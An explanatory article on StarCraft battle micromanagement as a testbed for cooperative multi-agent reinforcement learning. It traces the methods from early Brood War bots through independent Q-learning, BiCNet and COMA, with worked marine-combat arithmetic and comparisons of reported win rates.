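# StarCraft unit micromanagement as a benchmark for multi-agent reinforcement learning, and the move from StarCraft to StarCraft II

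## StarCraft battles and the problem of learning to cooperate

StarCraft is a science-fiction war game that Blizzard Entertainment released in 1998. An expansion, Brood War, followed the same year, and StarCraft II came out in 2010. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used both games to study reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. To study cooperation, they mostly use battles between two small groups of soldiers instead of the full game. Each soldier on one side has its own learned controller, the game's built-in script controls the other side, and researchers count how often the learners win. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), introduced in 2019, is a suite of such battles that many later papers on cooperative learning use as their test.

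### How a battle works

A full game of StarCraft runs in real time, with all players acting simultaneously. Each player commands one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), gathers resources, builds a base that produces an army, and tries to destroy the opponent's base. A "fog of war" hides the parts of the map where the player has no units. Justesen and Risi (2017), in *Learning Macromanagement in StarCraft from Replays using Deep Learning*, distinguish macromanagement from micromanagement. Macromanagement is the higher-level strategy of what to build, in what order, and how to respond to what the opponent is building. Micromanagement is the quick and accurate control of individual units, which is the only skill the battles in this literature test.

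A unit is a single soldier, vehicle or creature, and its hit points measure how much damage it can take before it dies. Protoss units also have shields, which absorb damage before the hit points start to fall and can grow back when the damage stops. *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2* (2014) lists the Zealot, a Protoss soldier that fights hand to hand, with 100 hit points and 50 shield points. A weapon's range is the farthest distance at which it can hit a target, and its cooldown is the minimum delay between attacks. Wounds do not weaken a unit's attack, so a marine (the basic Terran rifleman) with one hit point left shoots as hard as a fresh one.

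Five wounded enemies are therefore worse than four healthy ones, and much of micromanagement follows from this. Players use focus fire, in which several units shoot the same enemy until it dies, then move on to the next. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, warn against overkill, which means inflicting more damage on a unit than it takes to kill it. The same reasoning applies in defence. Usunier, Synnaeve and colleagues (2016), in *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies*, note that human experts move hurt units out of the fight to conserve firepower.

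Kiting exploits the cooldown between a unit's shots. *Neuroevolution for RTS Micro* (2018) describes it as a cycle in which a fast ranged unit fires at a slower melee enemy, runs out of reach, then turns and fires again. The unit loses little by moving, since it can't fire during the cooldown anyway, and if the timing is right the enemy never lands a hit.

### Five marines against five

The value of focus fire is easy to work out by hand. In StarCraft II, a marine has 45 hit points and does 6 damage per shot, according to *The Marine*, a page on Giant Bomb's video-game wiki. Suppose all the marines are within range of one another and fire in repeated, simultaneous volleys. Seven hits do 42 damage and leave a marine with 3 hit points, so a kill takes eight hits.

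If both sides pair off, every marine takes one hit per volley and all ten die in volley 8. With the 0.86-second cooldown listed on the wiki, that happens about six seconds after the first shot.

Now suppose one side concentrates its fire while the other still pairs off. Killing five enemies takes 40 hits, which five marines can deliver in eight volleys if none of them dies early or wastes a shot. In volley 1, all five marines hit the first enemy. In volley 2, three finish it off while the other two start on the second enemy, and so on. The table shows when each enemy dies in this ideal case and in a cruder version where all the marines shoot at one target until it dies.

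| Enemy marine | Dies in volley (no shot wasted) | Dies in volley (everyone on one target) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 4 |
| Third | 5 | 6 |
| Fourth | 7 | 8 |
| Fifth | 8 | 11 |

An enemy that dies in volley 5 has fired five shots, so the sum of each column is the number of hits the concentrating side takes. It takes 26 hits in the ideal case and 31 in the crude one, compared with 40 when both sides pair off. In the ideal case, only the fifth enemy lives long enough to land eight hits on the marine opposite and kill it, so the concentrating side wins with four survivors, one of which has 3 hit points left.

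The crude version wastes two shots on each of the first four kills. By the end of volley 8, the fourth and fifth enemies have each killed the marine opposite them, and three marines face one untouched enemy. The marines need three more volleys to kill it, during which it fires three more shots. Two of the marines can each survive all three shots, but the third has 9 hit points left and dies after two. The crude side therefore wins with three survivors, or with two if the enemy hits the weakened marine at least twice.

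Both versions win, so win rate, the share of battles won, would score them the same even though one fights distinctly better.

In a real battle, marines have to walk into range, and a marine at the end of the line may lose more shots by walking towards the common target than it gains by hitting it. The assumption about the enemy has some basis in the game. A StarCraft II unit without a specific target attacks the closest enemy, according to *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2*. Two facing lines that follow this rule will roughly pair off. The numbers are specific to StarCraft II. The StarCraft Compendium's *Terran Strategy*, Blizzard's guide to the older game, gives the Brood War marine 40 hit points and the same 6 damage, so a marine in that game dies on the seventh hit.

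A single commander could carry out the ideal plan fairly easily, but five marines making separate decisions would find it harder. In volley 2, exactly three of them must shoot the first enemy and exactly two the second, and all of them must choose at the same moment. There are ten equally good ways to divide them. If each marine chose its target independently at random, using the same odds, even the best odds would produce the right split only about 35 per cent of the time. The marines need a convention, such as "marines one to three finish the target", and in the research tasks they have to learn one themselves.

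### The problem in symbols

Researchers write down problems of this sort as a Dec-POMDP, short for decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the present actions. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a tuple, given here with Z for the observations:

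⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Zᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩

- I is the set of agents. In a StarCraft battle an agent is the controller of one allied unit.
- S is the set of states. A state is the full truth about the battle at one moment, including every unit's position and hit points.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from every agent makes a joint action **a**.
- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that joint action **a** turns state s into state s′. The rules of the game are in here, and so is the behaviour of the enemy.
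- R(s, **a**) is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- Zᵢ is the set of observations that agent i may receive, and O gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action and the state it led to.
- H is the number of steps before the episode ends, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

Agent i has access only to its history hᵢ, the sequence of its own past actions and observations, and not to the state. Its policy πᵢ maps that history to an action. The aim is to find the set of policies, one per agent, that maximizes the team's expected total reward. History matters because a single observation leaves out much of the state. In SMAC, for instance, an agent receives no information about anything beyond a fixed distance, so it cannot distinguish a distant teammate from a dead one, as Samvelyan and colleagues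 point out.

The private views make the problem hard. If every agent could observe the full state, each could work out the same joint plan and carry out its part. Without that common view, the team has to search over combinations of policies, which are rules for reacting to observation histories, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. With two agents that each have two possible actions and two possible observations, Amato's formula gives seven possible observation histories per agent over three steps. That allows 2⁷ = 128 policies per agent and 16,384 pairs of policies. With a fourth step, the number of pairs passes one billion. In the worst case, finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete, a class of problems for which the work grows roughly as an exponential of an exponential. For StarCraft battles, researchers therefore ask how good a policy a learning algorithm can find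 with a reasonable amount of practice, and don't expect it to find the best one.

### One commander or many

The obvious shortcut is to ignore the separateness of the agents and train a centralised controller, one policy that commands every allied unit. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the full game of StarCraft II, works this way. The drawback is the number of joint actions. 5m_vs_6m, one of the SMAC battles, sets five allied marines against six. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula for counting an agent's actions in SMAC: six plus the number of enemies. The six are moves in four directions, "stop", and a "no-op" that does nothing. Each enemy adds one attack action. A marine in 5m_vs_6m thus has 12 actions, and five marines have

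12 × 12 × 12 × 12 × 12 = 12⁵ = 248,832

joint actions at every step. That slightly overstates the real choice, because SMAC reserves the no-op for dead units. Five living marines with all six enemies in range have 11⁵ = 161,051 options. The growth is the real trouble. In the largest marine battle in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 27 marines fight 30 with 36 actions each, which makes about 10⁴² joint actions. A method that plainly lists a value for every joint action cannot even begin. If each agent rates only its own actions, five marines need 5 × 12 = 60 values per step, and 27 marines need 972.

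Most research on these battles uses centralised training with decentralised execution. Because the battles run in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use the full state and every agent's history during training. Once training ends, each agent must act on its own history alone. QMIX, a 2018 method, learns one value for the whole team during training, built from one estimate per agent, and afterwards each agent keeps only its own estimate. Amato knows of no formal definition of centralised training with decentralised execution, and includes any method that relies during learning on information or coordination the agents will lack later. By that standard, agents that share only a neural network during training qualify.

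### Independent Q-learning

The simplest approach skips the centralised part altogether. Independent Q-learning, which goes back to work by Tan in 1993, gives each agent an ordinary single-agent learning algorithm and lets it treat its teammates as part of the scenery. Agent i keeps a table of numbers Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), each an estimate of the total reward to come if it takes action aᵢ after history hᵢ. At every step it usually picks the action with the highest number and occasionally a random one, so that it keeps exploring. It then receives the team reward r and a new observation, which extends its history to hᵢ′, and it corrects the number it has just used:

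Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + α [ r + γ max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, ·) − Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ]

Here max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, ·) is the highest value in the table for any action after the new history. The bracket is the gap between the agent's new estimate, which uses the latest outcome, and its old one. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap the update closes. A StarCraft battle has far too many possible histories for a table, so a neural network with some form of memory replaces it, but the estimates are corrected on the same principle.

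The rule ignores the other agents, which causes two difficulties. One is credit assignment, or working out whose action earned the reward. In the crude version of the marine battle, all five marines shoot the first enemy in volley 2, although three hits would have finished it. If the kill earns the team 10 points, α is 0.1 and every value starts at zero, each of the five agents raises its value for "shoot the first enemy" from 0 to 1. Two of those shots achieved nothing, but their value rises as much as that of the other three. A marine that happened to be walking away would likewise raise its value for walking away. Over many battles these accidents partly average out, since walking away will not usually coincide with a kill, but noise from the other agents' behaviour still obscures each agent's signal, and that noise grows with the size of the team.

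The other difficulty is non-stationarity, which means that the problem an agent faces keeps changing while it learns. Suppose a marine learns early in training that shooting the leftmost enemy works well, because its teammates tend to shoot that enemy too. If the teammates later drift towards shooting the nearest enemy, the marine's action earns less reward than before, even with the same observations and the same game rules. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected return can change because other agents have updated their policies, even when its own policy and the environment stay fixed. This is also called the moving target problem, a name mentioned in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017).

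Q-learning provably converges to the right values under mild conditions when a single agent learns in a fully observable world. The proof assumes that the world follows fixed rules. If an agent's teammates had fixed policies, they would be part of those rules, and the agent would face an ordinary single-agent problem. Because the teammates are also learning, the guarantee no longer holds. Amato explains that an independent learner in effect estimates the value of its actions averaged over whatever its teammates did during training, including their poor early attempts.

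Even with perfect values for their own actions, agents can still fail to coordinate. For example, two marines might face two enemies that each take two more hits to kill. Both marines shooting the left enemy is as good as both shooting the right one, so each marine's table shows a tie. If they break the tie differently, they wound both enemies and kill neither. Neither table can show this problem, because the result depends on the pair of actions and each table has values only for one marine's own.

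Independent Q-learning often performs better than these problems suggest. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of theory and algorithms, observes that independent learners may fail to converge in theory yet can do acceptably in practice. Amato likewise calls the method very simple but capable of performing well. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much a team gains from a more elaborate method, and they require a task on which different research groups can compare their results.

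### What a benchmark is for

A benchmark is a task or set of tasks that many researchers run under the same conditions so that their results can be compared. Single-agent reinforcement learning had several by the mid-2010s, including the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari video games. Cooperative learning had nothing comparable. Samvelyan and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most papers tested their methods on one-off toy problems, which could be too simple or tuned to the algorithm under test. When every paper uses its own problem, a reader cannot tell whether a higher score comes from a better method or an easier problem.

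The same paper gives easier evaluation as one reason for choosing cooperative tasks. The result of a competitive game depends on the opponent. Program A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A, in which case no ranking of the three is correct. Researchers who report a win rate therefore have to name the opponents, and their choice can make a method look better than it is, whether or not they intend it. In a fully cooperative task, all the agents share one reward, so a single number scores the whole team, and higher is better.

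StarCraft battles have an opponent, but they count as cooperative because the enemy is the built-in AI, a Blizzard script that does not learn. It can therefore be treated as part of the transition function T, along with the walls and the cooldowns. Everyone faces the same opponent, but the choice of opponent still affects the results. In the five-against-five battle, perfect fire discipline left four survivors because each enemy marine fired at a different target. Against an enemy that concentrates its fire just as well, the same play ends in volley 18 with all ten marines dead.

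## Brood War battles under a single controller, 2010 to 2017

Researchers studied small battles separately from full strategy games well before they could apply deep learning to them. In *Heuristic Search Applied to Abstract Combat Games* (2005), Kovarsky and Buro studied simplified fights between a few mixed units as a "tactical sub-problem" on the way to strong computer opponents. Brood War became available for this kind of work in 2009 with the release of BWAPI, a community-built interface that lets programs read the game's state and give orders.

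In 2010, the AIIDE conference on AI in digital entertainment held its first StarCraft competition for bots. Two of its four tournaments tested only combat. Churchill (2016), in *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*, reports that six bots entered the tournament on flat ground and only two entered the one with more complex terrain. FreSCBot won both. EIS's *StarCraft AI Competition Results* (2010), published by the university lab that organised the event, attributes its play to finite-state machines, which are hand-written rules that switch a unit between a few modes of behaviour. FreSCBot also beat a self-described "hardcore" player from EIS in battles with dragoons, mutalisks and zealots. Because so few bots had entered, the organisers dropped both combat tournaments in 2011 and kept only the full game.

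### Looking ahead in a simplified game

A Brood War program can't easily choose moves by trying out possible continuations, as a chess program does. A single search may need millions of moves, but BWAPI cannot copy a battle in progress and runs the game at no more than 32 times normal speed. Churchill, Saffidine and Buro (2012), in *Fast Heuristic Search for RTS Game Combat Scenarios*, therefore wrote their own model of Brood War combat. The model included hit points, speeds and weapons, but left out fog of war, acceleration and collisions between units.

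The program ran alpha-beta search in this model, using a version of the classic chess method adapted to actions that take different amounts of time. It evaluated a position by simulating the rest of the battle with a simple script controlling both sides. It had five milliseconds per decision and controlled two to eight units against an equal army in mirrored positions. With a draw counted as half a win, it scored 92 per cent on average against seven scripts and 87 per cent against the best of them, which avoids overkill.

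The researchers then gave the search the opponent's script, so that it could look for the best reply to that script alone. Its scores rose to between 95 and 100 per cent. In any battle test with a fixed scripted enemy, a learner can also reach a high win rate by exploiting patterns in the script's behaviour, and may do much worse against an opponent that fights differently.

### Learning with a table

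Wender and Watson (2012), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Small Scale Combat in the Real-Time Strategy Game StarCraft*, used reinforcement learning instead of search. They compared versions of Q-learning and Sarsa, two closely related algorithms. Sarsa updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, while Q-learning uses the best one available. One-step Q-learning and a Sarsa variant that spreads credit over earlier actions did best, depending on whether the aim was high reward or fast learning. The learner could control only one unit at a time, and it was given a single fast, weak unit against six slower, stronger ones, so it had no teammates to cooperate with.

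Their follow-up, *Integrating Case-Based Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Strategy Game Micromanagement* (2014), added a fight of three units against eight and showed why tables do not scale. The program stored situations as cases and reused a case's values in similar situations. With an 80 per cent similarity threshold, it built up about 205 unit cases over 500 games and never tried 24 per cent of the possible case-action pairs. Raising the threshold to 95 per cent produced about 2,550 cases and left 85 per cent of the pairs untried. A neural network avoids this problem by estimating values for situations that did not occur in training, but early attempts performed poorly. Shantia and colleagues trained networks to control up to six units, with a win rate below 50 per cent according to Shao, Zhu and Zhao's *StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum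 Transfer Learning* (2018).

### Fifteen units choosing in turn

In 2016, Usunier and colleagues at Facebook AI Research applied deep networks to much larger battles and proposed them as benchmarks. They connected their learner to Brood War through TorchCraft, a library that links the game to machine learning software. They trained it on four battles:

- five marines against five
- fifteen marines against sixteen
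- two dragoons (ranged walkers) and three zealots on each side
- fifteen wraiths (fighter aircraft) against seventeen

In each battle, the enemy advances on the learner's units. The learner chooses an action for each of its units about 2.6 times a second. A unit can move in one of eight directions, hold its position, or attack any enemy on the map. When fifteen marines fight sixteen, each of the learner's marines has eight possible moves and sixteen possible targets. These 24 options alone give 24¹⁵, or about 5 × 10²⁰, joint actions.

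Their controller avoids that number by letting the units choose one after another. A unit's input includes the state of the battle and the orders that earlier units have already received. The game carries out all the orders together, so going last costs a unit nothing. Formally, this turns the battle into a new decision problem, the "greedy MDP", whose states have the form

(s, a₁, …, aₖ, uₖ₊₁)

where s is the state of the battle, a₁ to aₖ are the orders already chosen, and uₖ₊₁ is the next unit to choose. The reward is zero until the last unit has chosen, and then equals the damage dealt minus the damage taken in that step. An optimal policy for this new problem is also optimal for the original one. Fifteen marines now need 15 × 24 = 360 scores per step.

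Choosing in turn also removes the coordination problem that five marines would face if they chose separately. A Brood War marine dies on the seventh hit, so if all five fire at the same enemy marine in the first volley, two more hits will kill it. In the second volley, once two marines have orders to shoot that enemy, the next marine's input contains both orders, so that marine can pick another target without having learned a convention in advance.

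### One random change per battle

Usunier and colleagues found that the random actions Q-learning uses to explore mostly disorganise the army in these battles, so it loses quickly and the learner gets little useful feedback. If each of fifteen units acted at random one time in ten, all fifteen would follow the plan at only about 21 per cent of steps (0.9¹⁵). Tactics such as focus fire also have to last for a while before their effect is clear, and randomness at each step keeps interrupting them.

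The alternative was to randomise the policy once, before the battle, and then follow it without further randomness. The network describes each possible order c in state s by a list of numbers Ψ(s, c), and its last layer turns the list into a score with a list of weights w. The unit takes the order with the highest score. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a random direction u, a list of numbers of length 1, and change the weights to w + δu, where δ is small.
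2. Play the whole battle with the changed weights and record the total reward R.
3. Update the original weights in proportion to the result. In simplified form, w ← w + ηRu, where η is the learning rate.

After each battle, the weights move towards the change that was tried if the total reward was positive, and away from it if the total was negative. Over many battles, these updates point roughly in the direction that improves the expected reward. The search is called "zero-order" because it uses only the value of the result and no derivatives of the game. It learns slowly when there are many weights to randomise, so the researchers used it only for the last layer. They trained the rest of the network by ordinary backpropagation from a rough estimate of the gradient, which they justify only in part.

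The table gives win rates in per cent over 1,000 test battles. In the "no orders" column, the built-in AI controls the allied units as well. REINFORCE is a standard method that samples actions at random and makes those followed by high reward more likely.

| Battle | No orders | Best scripted baseline | Q-learning | REINFORCE | Zero-order search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines v 5 | 84 | 96 | 99 | 92 | 100 |
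| 15 marines v 16 | 81 | 81 | 13 | 19 | 79 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots a side | 49 | 83 | 61 | 69 | 90 |
| 15 wraiths v 17 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 14 | 49 |

Zero-order search clearly beat the other learners in the three harder battles, which supports the argument about exploration. The absolute scores are less impressive beside those of the scripted policies. With 15 marines against 16, the best learned policy did no better than giving no orders, which wins 81 per cent of the time because the enemy has to walk into the defenders' fire.

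The policies also transferred unevenly to armies of other sizes. The zero-order policy trained on fifteen marines against sixteen won only 17 per cent of battles with eighteen against twenty, while giving no orders won 63 per cent. The wraith policy won 76 per cent at eighteen against twenty, compared with 71 per cent for the best script. None of the networks learned to pull a badly hurt unit out of the fight, which is a basic skill for human experts. According to Usunier and colleagues, these experts can win all of the battles.

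*An Analysis of Model-Based Heuristic Search Techniques for StarCraft Combat Scenarios*, a 2017 workshop paper by Churchill, Lin and Synnaeve, tested a newer search method on the same four battles in the actual game. The method assigns each unit one of several scripts and tests the combinations in a simulator. With draws counted as half a win, it scored 94 per cent with the wraiths, against 49 for the learned policy. A single hand-written script that kited while avoiding overkill scored 88. The learned policy's 49 per cent had looked much stronger than it was because the 2016 baselines did not include kiting.

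The search did badly with ground troops, scoring 22 per cent with fifteen marines against sixteen, although it won every battle inside its simulator. The simulator ignored collisions, so the search ordered marines to walk through one another. Wraiths did not have this problem because they fly and do not collide. The learned policy's main advantage was that it had trained in the real game and needed no simulator.

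### Passing information along a line of units

Peng, Wen and colleagues (2017), in *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets*, let the units exchange information before any of them acted. Their system, BiCNet, uses a recurrent network, a type that usually reads a sequence such as a sentence and carries a summary forward from each word to the next. In BiCNet the sequence is the line of allied units. One chain of summaries runs from the first unit to the last, and another runs back. For unit i with input xᵢ, the basic structure is

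fᵢ = F(xᵢ, fᵢ₋₁),  bᵢ = B(xᵢ, bᵢ₊₁),  aᵢ = G(fᵢ, bᵢ)

where fᵢ and bᵢ are the forward and backward summaries and aᵢ is the unit's action. Through the two chains, each action can depend on every unit's input. All units share the same F, B and G, so the network does not grow with the army. Their order in the line is fixed, which gives otherwise identical marines different roles and helps them break ties between equally good plans.

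A second network of the same kind, the critic, estimates how good the actions are. Its training signal flows back along the chains, so training can adjust what one unit passes on according to how well its teammates then do. Each action consists of three numbers: a probability of attacking, a direction and a distance.

After training, BiCNet won all 100 test games with 20 marines against 30 zerglings (fast melee units). It won 92 per cent of games with 5 marines against 5, 71 per cent with 15 marines against 16, 64 per cent with 10 marines against 13 zerglings, and 53 per cent with 15 wraiths against 17. Peng and colleagues also describe tactics that BiCNet learned without human examples. In one, four dragoons took turns drawing the attacks of an ultralisk, a huge melee unit, while the others shot it.

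BiCNet had the highest win rate in three of the five battles, by three, six and seven percentage points over the next-best method, and tied for the highest in a fourth. Each result came from 100 games, and over that many games a policy that wins 60 per cent of the time in the long run will often score anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent, so none of those leads is convincing on its own.

The benefit of communication is clearer with five marines against five, where controllers that shared no information won only 31 per cent of games. But with 20 marines against 30 zerglings, they won 94 per cent, and the built-in AI won every game when it controlled the marines. Peng and colleagues found no concrete meaning in the messages units passed to one another in StarCraft. They had more success in a toy game in which five agents each receive a number and must output the sum of all five. BiCNet's average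 error was 0.52, compared with 13.92 for agents without communication.

### Same names, different battles

Three of these battles also appear in the 2016 experiments, so the two sets of results should be comparable. The table shows the win rates from both papers for three controllers. Peng and colleagues reimplemented the 2016 method for the zero-order column.

| Battle | Built-in AI, 2016 | Built-in AI, 2017 | Attack closest, 2016 | Attack closest, 2017 | Zero-order, 2016 | Zero-order, 2017 |
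|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines v 5 | 84 | 72 | 94 | 70 | 100 | 91 |
| 15 marines v 16 | 81 | 61 | 81 | 67 | 79 | 63 |
| 15 wraiths v 17 | 10 | 44 | 20 | 30 | 49 | 42 |

A weaker reimplementation could explain the last pair of columns, but not the others. The built-in AI does not learn, yet with the wraiths it won 10 per cent of battles in one set-up and 44 per cent in the other. The battles must have differed in something other than the number and type of units. Peng and colleagues note that the result depends partly on which side attacks first. BiCNet's 71 per cent with fifteen marines against sixteen is therefore not comparable with the 79 per cent from 2016.

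### What a single controller avoids

Usunier and colleagues set aside imperfect information and treated the units only as a way to organise a large set of actions. Their controller received the state of every unit on the map. It could order a unit to attack a distant enemy, and the game would move the unit into range first. The scripted enemy advanced in much the same way, using the game's attack-move command. BiCNet's units received a shared observation alongside their local views, and even after training they needed one another's summaries as input at every step.

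These conditions make it hard to draw conclusions about decentralised cooperation. A central controller with full information can reproduce any set of separate policies, because it can compute each unit's action from that unit's own history. The best central controller is therefore at least as good as the best decentralised team, and may be far better. A win by a central controller shows that the battle is winnable, but not that units acting only on their own observations could win it.

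Some of the battles also require little cooperation. The rule "attack the closest enemy" uses only information about a unit's own surroundings, yet in 2016 it won 94 per cent of the five-marine battles and 81 per cent of those with fifteen units against sixteen. A high score in these battles may therefore be poor evidence of either teamwork or decentralisation.

### Starting with easier battles

Shao and colleagues came closer to separate control. They contrast the two central controllers with COMA, a 2017 method with decentralised agents. In their own system, each unit feeds its own inputs to a shared network and chooses its own action. The inputs are its hit points, its weapon's cooldown, its last action, and the distances to other units and obstacles in eight directions. A unit beyond the sight range still adds a small fixed value to the total for its direction, so an agent can tell the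 rough direction of distant units but not how far away they are.

The researchers' main idea was to train a network on easy battles and reuse it in harder ones. After about 3,000 battles, three goliaths (armoured walkers) learned to beat six zealots every time. When the same network then fought 20 zerglings, its win rate reached 100 per cent within 4,000 battles, while a network trained from scratch stayed below 60 per cent. For ten marines against 13 zerglings, the researchers first trained on three smaller battles and reached a win rate of 97 per cent.

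They compared this result with BiCNet's 64 per cent. Their baseline figures match those of Peng and colleagues almost exactly, which suggests that they copied the numbers instead of rerunning the methods. Some of the 33-point gap may come from differences in set-up, since battles with the same name had already differed so much.

The action set also helped. Each unit had eight moves and one attack action, which automatically targeted the weakest enemy in range. Marines standing close together would tend to shoot the same enemy, so they didn't have to learn focus fire.

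## One agent per unit: the decentralised Brood War tasks of 2017

In 2017, a group at the University of Oxford released two papers in which every allied unit in a Brood War battle has its own agent. Each agent observes only the area around its unit and chooses an action without knowing its teammates' choices. The enemy is still the built-in AI. The group connected its agents to the game through TorchCraft, which it extended so that several agents could act at once.

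### Old battles, new teammates

In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) used two battles, one with three marines against three and one with five against five. An agent can move, attack a particular enemy, stop or do nothing. For each unit in view, it receives the distance, relative position, hit points and weapon cooldown. The team earns a reward for the damage it inflicts plus, at the end, the total hit points of its surviving marines. The agents learn by independent Q-learning, with neural networks in place of tables.

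Deep Q-learning normally uses experience replay. The program stores every step of its past battles and trains on random samples from this memory, so it can learn from the same battle many times and avoid overfitting to the most recent ones. When one agent learns alone in a fixed world, old records stay valid because the same action in the same situation still has the same consequences. In a team, each agent treats its teammates as part of the world, so old records become outdated as the teammates learn and change their behaviour.

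Suppose a marine fires at the leftmost enemy in battle 50, when its four teammates still act almost at random. The enemy survives and kills the marine. By battle 2,000 the teammates reliably shoot the leftmost enemy, so the same shot would help kill it. The record from battle 50 is still in the replay memory, but it contains nothing to indicate that the teammates were much worse then. Earlier researchers had kept the memory short or switched replay off, which wastes data and can make training unstable.

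One remedy is to give each stored step a weight. The program records how likely the teammates were to choose the actions they chose. When it later trains on that step, it multiplies the squared error by

weight = π_now(**a**₋ᵢ) / π_then(**a**₋ᵢ)

where **a**₋ᵢ is the list of actions taken by every agent except agent i, and the two terms are the probabilities of that list under the teammates' current and old policies. This is importance sampling, a standard statistical correction for data that come from the wrong distribution. Steps in which the teammates did something they would no longer do count for little.

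But this soon becomes true of nearly all of them. Suppose each teammate chose at random among ten actions, each with probability 0.1. Late in training, it acts at random 2 per cent of the time and otherwise takes its preferred action. If the stored action is the one it now prefers, its ratio is 0.982/0.1, or about 9.8. Otherwise the ratio is 0.002/0.1, or 0.02. The ratios of four teammates are multiplied together. In about 95 per cent of random steps, at most one of the four chose the action it now prefers, and the product is below 0.0001. In the rare step where all four did, the product is about 9,300.

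Foerster and colleagues clipped the weights to between 0.01 and 2 and scaled them for the size of the team. This stabilises training but makes the correction less exact. Even without these changes, the correction is exact only if agents observe the full state. When they observe only part of it, the value of an action also depends on their teammates' histories, in ways too complicated to compute.

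The other remedy keeps the old records at full weight and labels them by age. An agent's learning problem would stop shifting if its network received its teammates' policies as input, but those policies are themselves large neural networks. Foerster and colleagues noticed that the agent only has to tell apart the policies that occur in its memory, which form a single sequence over the course of training. The training iteration and the exploration rate, which is the share of actions that agents choose at random, are enough to mark a policy's place in that sequence. They called this pair of numbers a fingerprint and added it to every observation. When they gave a trained network the same opening observation with different exploration rates, its value estimate rose smoothly as the rate fell.

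With feed-forward networks, which respond only to the current observation, the fingerprint improved performance greatly and the weights improved it slightly. Using both gave no further benefit. Plain replay beat no replay in every case, so training on misleading data was better than training on too little data.

The remedies made less difference to recurrent networks, which carry a memory of the battle so far. Neither helped in the three-marine battle, and only the fingerprint helped in the five-marine battle. This is because the course of a battle shows roughly when in training it was recorded. If teammates wander about and shoot at random, the record must come from early in training. To check this, the researchers tried to predict the exploration rate from the network's internal state halfway through a battle, using a simple linear model. The predictions were reasonably accurate even for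 a network that had never received the rate as an input.

The group did not report absolute win rates for these experiments. The results rank the variants against one another but do not show how well any of them fought compared with a script or a centralised controller.

### Crediting one marine at a time

Replay with fingerprints deals with changing teammates, but it doesn't show whether an agent's own action earned the reward. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) addressed that problem with COMA, an actor-critic method that trains two networks. The actor, or policy, turns an agent's own history into a probability for each action. The critic estimates how much reward the team can expect, and training makes an action more likely if the critic rates it above some baseline. The agents share one actor network, but each gives it its own history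 and identity number. The critic receives the full state and everyone's actions, which is allowed because it is used only during training.

The method builds on an older idea, difference rewards, which compare the team's reward with what it would have earned if one agent had taken some default action instead. Computing them exactly requires a separate simulation for each agent, and someone has to choose the default. COMA uses the critic's predictions instead of simulations, and an average over the agent's own possible actions instead of a default:

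Aᵢ(s, **a**) = Q(s, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | hᵢ) Q(s, (**a**₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ))

Here Q(s, **a**) is the critic's estimate for the joint action the team took in state s. The sum averages the critic's estimates over every action a′ᵢ available to agent i, weighted by how likely its policy was to choose each one, with the teammates' actions held fixed. The difference between the two, called the advantage, isolates the effect of agent i's choice given what everyone else did.

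Suppose that in the five-marine battle, all five marines shot the first enemy in volley 1. A Brood War marine has 40 hit points, so this enemy has 10 left and two more hits will kill it. COMA's reward includes the damage inflicted and 10 points for a kill. The table includes only these two parts of the reward for volley 2, with each marine assumed to be equally likely to shoot the first or the second enemy.

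| Shots in volley 2 | Team reward | Marine in question | Reward if it alone had switched | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at the first enemy | 20 | Any of the five | 26 | −3 |
| Two at the first, three at the second | 38 | One of the two | 30 | +4 |
| Two at the first, three at the second | 38 | One of the three | 32 | +3 |

In the top row, the team kills the first enemy, but every marine learns to shoot that enemy less often in that situation because the others would have killed it anyway. With the better split, all five get a positive signal. If a marine walks away while its teammates make the kill, its advantage cannot be positive, since shooting would have earned the team at least as much.

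Subtracting the average does not bias the learning. For any baseline b that does not depend on the agent's own action, the expected contribution to the update is

b Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) = b ∇ Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) = b ∇ 1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. What the baseline does change is the noise. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) proves that the extra variance from teammates' exploration can grow linearly with the number of agents, and that COMA's baseline removes the number of agents from the order of that excess.

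The formula also needs to be efficient to compute. COMA's critic takes the teammates' actions as inputs and outputs one value for each action of agent i. With five marines and 12 actions each, the critic needs 12 outputs instead of one for each of the 248,832 joint actions.

Changing one action at a time can lead the team to settle for a worse plan. Suppose two marines are both shooting the left enemy, and each enemy takes two more hits to kill. Killing the right one would be worth more, but if either marine switches alone, neither enemy dies. Each marine's advantage is therefore higher for staying on the left.

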